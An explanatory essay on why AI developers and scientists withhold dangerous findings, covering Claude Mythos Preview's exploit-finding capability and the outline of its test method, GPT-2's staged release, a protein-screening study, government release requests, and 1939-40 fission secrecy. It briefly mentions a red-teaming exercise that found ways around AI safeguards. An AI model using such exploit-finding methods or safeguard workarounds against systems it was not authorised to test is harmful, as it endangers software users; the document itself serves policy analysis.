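# Voluntary restraint on publishing sensitive AI findings, and what leaks and outside inference reveal anyway

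## What does it mean to hold back an AI finding voluntarily?

Voluntary restraint on publication means holding back a finding, by choice or by agreement, when no law penalises publishing it. Physicists, biologists, cryptographers, computer-security researchers and newspaper editors have all done this, mostly because they feared what somebody might do with the finding. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision about how much to disclose when their staff learn that a model can do something dangerous, or find a cheaper way to build a capable one.

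The risk is usually called an information hazard, a term from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone to cause it. Some hazards are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others are general ideas. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared weapons programme needs, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb works makes others more likely to try and succeed. Even discussing published material can add to the danger, because an adversary with too many places to search can learn from the discussion where to look.

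Trying to conceal an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls that the memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. He declined to estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore identifies a risk but does not settle whether to publish it.

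### Existence, level, method and artefact

A developer can withhold four things about a finding: its existence (that a model has a capability), its level (how strong the capability is), the method (how the developer obtained it) and the artefact (the model, code or data itself). It can share each with a different audience at a different time. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publication is never all or nothing, since a company may share one item with the public, another with screened applicants and a third with a few named people.

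Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software, shows how the four can be disclosed separately. Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models), disclosed the model's existence by announcing it on 7 April 2026, and also published a good deal about its level of capability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, they gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Mythos Preview produced 181, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

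Anthropic also disclosed part of its method. The team put the target program in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. To save effort, they had the model rate each of the program's files from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A fresh copy of the model then checked each bug report. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and withheld the details of nearly all the flaws the model had found.

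Existence is the hardest of these to keep secret, because anyone who hears of it can repeat it in a sentence. Wasil and colleagues point out that publication can't be undone, whereas a company that waits can always publish later. In this case, secrecy would also have conflicted with Anthropic's aim of having other organisations use the model to repair their software, which they could hardly do without knowing that it existed.

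A model's level of capability is somewhat easier to hold back. Someone who has heard only that a model finds flaws cannot tell whether it succeeds twice or 181 times without either the developer's test results or access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. A developer can therefore keep the level secret only while it controls who may run the model and what they may say afterwards.

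A method is in some respects easier to keep secret than a capability level, because an announcement need not reveal it and watching a product at work often reveals little. But engineers remember methods, and another team may find the same one independently. Anthropic says that it never trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, there was no special method to hide, and a competitor whose models improve generally could reach the same capability without learning anything from Anthropic.

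The artefact is usually the easiest part to keep secret because it is stored in a specific place. A large model is a file that no employee could memorise, and customers can use it over the internet without holding a copy. Theft is still serious, because a thief who takes the file gains the capability without needing to understand how the model was built. Smaller artefacts are harder to keep secret. The description of a software flaw, for example, may be only a page long and easy to pass on.

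### Who makes the promise, and to whom

In the simplest form of voluntary restraint, one developer decides alone to withhold a finding, as Anthropic did with the flaws. It doesn't have to persuade or police anyone else. But it also can't stop other companies from publishing, so the finding stays out of circulation only until another company reaches it and decides to release it.

An agreement among developers is meant to close that gap, but it requires competitors to trust each other. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that trust comes most easily in safety work that gives little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for orders. The nearest thing to a general pact among American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and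 Nvidia signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord's four voluntary commitments cover internal controls on models, a team to oversee those controls, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results. None of them requires a company to withhold a finding, but the signatories said they would meet regularly to set standards, which could in principle include a rule on publication.

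Developers that agree with each other to withhold findings face a legal risk that a developer acting alone does not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a joint effort to slow AI development could breach antitrust law and that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking that law by agreeing to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. The suit concerns products and does not directly address publishing, but it suggests that a company may be free to withhold findings on its own yet risk a lawsuit if it agrees with others to do so.

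Journalists can agree to a press embargo or agree to stay silent, and people easily confuse the two. An embargo settles only when a story is published. A journal or company gives reporters a paper early, and they agree to print nothing before a set date or event, which gives them time to read it and call other experts. Reporters lose little by waiting because they know the story will run, and anyone who breaks the embargo risks losing early access next time. An agreement to stay silent sets no date. The newsroom gives up the story altogether, or until its editors judge that the danger has passed, without knowing whether a rival has the same material.

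Computer security has a practice that resembles the embargo. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. To address this, they promised to publish each flaw no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting it, and they printed cryptographic hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once the text is published, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held all along. The hashes depend on the deadline, because nobody can check them until the documents are published.

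In the remaining form, a government official asks a developer, scientist or editor to hold something back, and the person agrees although no law requires it. Such a request differs from prior restraint, a legal order that forbids publication in advance. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because a company that sells to the government or needs its permits may doubt that it is free to refuse.

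A government can also withhold its own research, which is a separate matter. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a security conference in Virginia found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The exercise was part of a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which never published the resulting report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relayed an account from people familiar with the matter that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment. If that account is accurate, the motive was political, and no developer took part in the decision.

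### Classified, proprietary or merely unreleased

Under classification, the state decides by law what stays secret and can punish those who disclose it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American statutes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons by default, without an official having to examine each document. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that bear on national security. The paper proposes a similar rule for AI that would require high-risk organisations to submit their results to a verification authority before publishing them. A company that kept quiet because of such a rule would be obeying it, so its silence would not be evidence that voluntary restraint works.

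Trade secrecy is closer to voluntary restraint and harder to tell apart from it. Firms guard valuable knowledge, as Bostrom notes, with non-disclosure agreements, physical security, and pay schemes that discourage employees from leaving. A company may publish its own secret whenever it likes, but its engineers can be sued for doing so. The same silence can therefore be voluntary for the firm and compulsory for its employees. The two practices differ in their reasons. A trade secret protects an advantage over competitors, and its owner has no cause to keep it once the advantage is gone, whereas a finding withheld because of the harm it could do ought to stay withheld even when publishing would be profitable. Outsiders can tell which reason is at work only when the two conflict, and they seldom see such a case.

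A decision not to release a model is different again, since it concerns a product. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market but described it in a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card without selling the model. Anthropic also explained the limited release publicly. A main reason, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, was that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

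A company can also do the reverse and sell access to a model while publishing nothing about how it built it. Keeping a model unreleased does not remove every danger, either. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

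### Why AI findings raise the question

Voluntary restraint comes up often in AI for three reasons. First, few organisations hold the findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI in which the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%, and it counts only 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for frontier models in 2025. A group that small could conceivably agree to hold findings back. Second, the methods can often be stated briefly. A 2022 DeepMind paper on a model called Chinchilla argued, in essence, that developers should enlarge the training data in step with the model, and Wasil and colleagues think that it may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist,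 Jakub Pachocki, likewise refers to a long history in the field of "simple insights being missed for years". Third, a company that wants to keep such an insight from its rivals behaves just like one that wants to keep it from people who would misuse it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reports that techniques for building better models increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, and argues that developers and governments may need to restrict their publication for safety.

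Safety and commercial reasons for secrecy overlap most for methods. Companies often have a commercial interest in publicising a capability's existence and level, since impressive results attract investors and talented researchers. A company can also have a commercial reason to hide a level and a safety reason to reveal it. Pachocki's essay disclosed OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text, a measure that companies usually treat as a closely guarded trade secret, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

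If researchers withhold a finding without comment, outsiders cannot tell why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective secrecy, and proposes that a committee decide each case. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and at least one outside expert, though a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary. The dangerous details would stay secret, but the publication would name the people who decided to withhold them, and they would sign a public log of the decision.

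## What have AI developers held back, and why?

Since 2019, AI developers that feared misuse of a capability have usually announced it but withheld the model or data behind it. Five cases are publicly documented well enough to show what the developer withheld, for how long and for what stated reason. None involved a binding agreement between competing developers to stay silent, although members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share some information about risks with each other.

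### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and could translate and summarise a little without being trained to. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and described the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released a much smaller version instead.

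OpenAI therefore disclosed that the capability existed and much about its level, but withheld the full model and its training data. The small version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full one. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt to large language models.

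In May 2019, OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full model with a schedule, which it called a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% the size of the full model and the next was roughly a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model under partnership agreements. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists four sizes released over nine months, which puts the release of the full model in November 2019.

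One objection to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was that Photoshop had let people make fake media for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fakes had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true. It also argued that withholding the model would help researchers form the habit of considering misuse before release, which they would need when they built more powerful systems.

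Withholding the model also made it hard to check the claim that it was dangerous, because most researchers could test only the small version. Those with early access might fear that the developer would withdraw it if they published unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives a model early, so that testers' access does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

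OpenAI reported on the experiment in August 2019, before releasing the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, which summarizes the report, says the company had found no malicious use of the versions then available. Its partners had found that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

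The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret because it concerned only the smaller versions, and OpenAI would have found the same thing whether its restraint worked or the model was never very dangerous. The replications are more informative. Five groups rebuilt the full model before OpenAI released it, so withholding it delayed capable teams by a few months at most. Some of those groups also chose a staged release, though no agreement required it, which suggests that OpenAI's example may have influenced them.

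A staged release also fails if someone leaks the model partway through. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the model's weights (its trained parameters) later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

### Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tightened its publication policy, reportedly because of competition. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Researchers often had to convince several staff members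 that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

The policy mostly delays the disclosure of methods. Its main target seems to be algorithmic insight, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Google had reason to regret giving such insights away, because OpenAI built its GPT models using the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer work for general use now. Investors had worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying that the company had come to care more about products and less about publishing results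 for the public good.

The embargo's length also fits a commercial motive. A dangerous technique will usually still be dangerous after six months, but a competitive lead may well be gone. A short delay can improve safety when someone uses it to prepare a defence, as software makers do when they fix a flaw, but none of the accounts of DeepMind's policy mentions such preparation.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google blocked papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared them unfavorably with others. Blocking the unfavorable comparisons does little to protect know-how, since rivals would learn little from them about how to build a model. It does keep customers from learning where Gemini's performance is disappointing. Outsiders cannot tell how often Google blocked papers, because the scientists who described the practice spoke anonymously and the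 papers remain unseen.

The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation, The Next Web reported. Google also drew criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual source of safety information, after promising at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to Fortune (2025), a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. The public could use the model before it could read about the risks, the reverse of what happened with GPT-2.

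### Tiered access in a study of AI-designed proteins

Microsoft scientists kept a finding about AI and DNA screening confidential for about two years, then published it with restrictions on the most sensitive data. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences linked to toxins or dangerous pathogens. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat that screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that, in computer-based studies, the tools could produce modified versions of dangerous proteins that the screening missed.

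The team handled this much as security researchers handle a software flaw. It sent its synthetic sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched their software, each version missed only a few per cent of these sequences, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Microsoft says that DNA synthesis companies around the world received the fix. The study, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

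Publication created a second problem, because other scientists need data to check a result and this data included designs for potential toxins. The team chose tiered access. Anyone can read the paper and learn that the weakness existed and how far the patches reduced it, but only vetted applicants can get the more sensitive data, such as the AI-generated sequences. They apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a neutral third party, so a scientist who hopes to challenge the study can seek the evidence without asking Microsoft for it.

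The team kept the finding secret from the public until the fix was ready, and it still withholds part of the artefact. A description of an ordinary software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the patch, but the protein sequences could stay dangerous for longer because even the updated software misses a few of them.

The secrecy appears to have held, helped by favourable circumstances. The few organisations that had to know about the weakness could also repair it, and Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to hide the finding or rush it out. Microsoft also credits the project with a modified approach to peer review. It remains uncertain how much danger the restrictions avert. The researchers judged whether their redesigned proteins would work by using software to predict how they would fold, which cannot establish that a protein would be toxic.

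### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar choice on a far larger scale when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model and nearly all the flaws it had found. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reasoned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders should have them first. Some material about the model also became public by accident.

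Eleven partner organisations joined at the launch, including Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

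Anthropic wanted to develop safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and refine them on a less risky model, before selling a model this capable to the general public. By June, it had released a later model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that many users found too broad. On 6 October 2026, it expanded its scheme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. Users without special approval can now buy models with safeguards that block certain requests, whereas Anthropic had previously withheld a whole model from them.

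Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers. As far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629 of these, or about one in eight. A shortage of human reviewers slows the process, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many more flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

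Outsiders can follow this backlog through a ledger of 7,349 entries, which discloses each finding in steps. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry shows only a date and a hash of the details. After the report goes out, the entry shows the flaw's severity. The affected software's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period closes. Readers can therefore see how many findings the company is withholding without learning where the flaws are.

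Anthropic's promises about timing may conflict. Anthropic said in the Glasswing announcement that it would reveal a flaw's details once it was fixed, but Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 90 plus 45 days after the report. If a maintainer hasn't produced a patch by then, Anthropic must either break its deadline or publish a flaw that attackers can still use. This could happen often, since about seven in eight of the reported flaws are unpatched.

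The head start that Anthropic wanted to give defenders was probably short. On 26 June 2026, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as many tokens. OpenAI made that measurement itself, on one test, but officials in Washington also thought the two models were comparable and asked OpenAI to limit the release.

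### GPT-5.6 and the White House's request

In June 2026, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

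OpenAI complied. It described the model and published some test results, but limited access to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI also delayed publishing its fuller set of test results until the general release.

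The restriction lasted 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then set the public launch for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green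 light. A White House official objected in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and left the timing and scope of releases entirely to the companies.

OpenAI's account makes the decision look less voluntary. The company wrote that this kind of government process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That wording implies that OpenAI thought refusing would delay the general release or put it at risk.

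It had a recent example to consider. On 12 June, two weeks before the preview, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

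Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but had to obey it. OpenAI's case was between compulsion and free choice. The company was under no order, but it knew that the government had just used export controls to take a competitor's best models off the market. Axios' source said that OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic received its order, which is evidence against treating the request as a mere threat.

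Accounts differ even on how customers were selected. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers had to obtain government clearance first. It also quoted Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who sees "a backdoor licensing regime" in the government's recent use of its existing powers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained in the same article of an informal system without consistent rules. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's move a "power grab" in The National (2026).

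These critics worry that a company cannot appeal a request or check it against published criteria. That also makes the restraint hard to assess. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because such tests cannot capture every way of misusing a model. The company thus cited both its own safety concern and a government request. Its objections to the process suggest that the request determined how narrow the preview was.

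### Telling safety from commercial motives

What a developer conceals gives outsiders some evidence about its motive. Safety cannot explain why DeepMind would block papers in which Gemini compared badly with its rivals. Competition does not easily explain why Anthropic kept quiet about flaws in other people's software, since publishing them would not have revealed any of its own know-how. The motive for limiting access to a model is harder to infer, because limits can keep a dangerous tool from criminals but can also make a product seem exclusive and support a high price.

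A company that lets others decide who gets access offers better evidence of a safety motive than one that keeps control, because it gives up much of the commercial benefit. The protein researchers gave the decision to an outside body, which left Microsoft less room to favour friends or customers. Anthropic ran its own programme, though it suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over such work. OpenAI discussed its list with the government, whose officials have no AI model to sell but may have political preferences.

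Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that Anthropic's warnings were a sales technique. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release makes a striking claim about the model's power that most people cannot test, and it alarms organisations that might buy protection. Altman compared this to building a bomb and then offering to sell the people under it a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He added that fear helps justify leaving control of AI to a few companies that consider themselves trustworthy, but conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

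One reply is that the danger was real. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote in the title of his post on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Better evidence came by November, when outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic hired those firms, but the maintainers who patched 629 flaws had no evident reason to favor the company. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found a significant improvement in its own tests of Mythos Preview.

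This answers the suspicion that Anthropic invented the threat, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising. Fortune (2026) wrote that fear of Mythos might be justified and that fear is "also pretty effective marketing". The programme's terms do not settle the question either. The $100 million Anthropic announced was free use for participants, not a price, which weakens Altman's comparison. But free use can attract customers who later pay, and the price that followed was five times what OpenAI charged for text sent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction cost Anthropic money without knowing what it would have earned by selling the model to everyone.

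Altman, who heads a competing company, had himself used language similar to Anthropic's, though that does not make his criticism wrong. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in 2023 he signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that he later likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. OpenAI also did what he had criticised in the Mythos announcement when its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol called the model the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity at a time when most readers could not use it.

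## When have scientists agreed not to publish, and did it work?

Competing AI developers still have no agreement to withhold sensitive findings, but scientists in other fields have tried to reach one. The best-documented attempt concerned nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. Physicists failed to agree in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, with nearly the same proposal and many of the same people. Biologists and cryptographers have since tried other arrangements, with mixed results.

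### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began asking colleagues for secrecy years before they had any dangerous results to withhold. In 1933 he realised that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus made it emit two more, those could strike other nuclei and start an enormously powerful chain reaction. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent to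 make money.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both wanted to be conservative, but they disagreed, mainly about what that meant when the danger was uncertain. Fermi wanted to play down a chain reaction that he thought unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

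On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if the physicists in New York agreed on any steps to stop publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, which could carry a chain reaction from one nucleus to the next.

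The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to abide by the majority, and asked the journal to delay printing. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also argued that Joliot would have to join eventually, because otherwise the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs.

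On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban's, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed the plan, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers on the subject. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, went along with the plan, though he doubted anyone could keep important results from military experts. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

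Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press already knew about the Carnegie group's work. This objection rested partly on a misunderstanding. The Carnegie group had seen only the neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction, but a news service had wrongly reported that the French result merely confirmed theirs. Szilard explained the difference and asked again, but Joliot answered that he wanted to publish at once.

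Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's 1945 history of the bomb project for the US government, attributes the refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart gives further reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues feared that rivals would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for work on nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact seem more plausible. Joliot's group also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.

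On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Both countries started official research programmes. The Columbia physicists gave up withholding their papers after less than a month and had the *Physical Review* print them.

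The plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, since any one of them could reveal the findings by publishing alone (a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse). Even with French agreement, the physicists could not have hidden the general idea. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes it as common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. Szilard's plan could have withheld a measurement, but German physicists might well have made it themselves. The plan would most likely have helped by delaying the letters to Berlin, though nobody can say by how long.

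### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing much as before. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would intervene. He suggested to its chairman, Lyman Briggs, that physicists who were not yet well known be paid extra if they gave up publishing. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

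Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. John Tate, the journal's editor, confirmed by letter on 14 February that he would hold the manuscript until Szilard released it. Szilard also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

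In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and without realizing it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

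Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted. They had failed to connect their work on new elements with fission, and were not defying anyone. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The letter exposed a weakness in leaving the decision to each author, since scientists can't withhold a result if they don't recognise that it is dangerous.

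Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Smyth dates the proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit recalled in Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975) that the council set up a publications committee headed by Frank Jewett. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium and immediately began writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

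Editors sent Breit papers related to fission before printing them, and he mailed the papers to other physicists for comment. The subcommittee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors and leading scientists agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks, Weart writes, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research without government participation.

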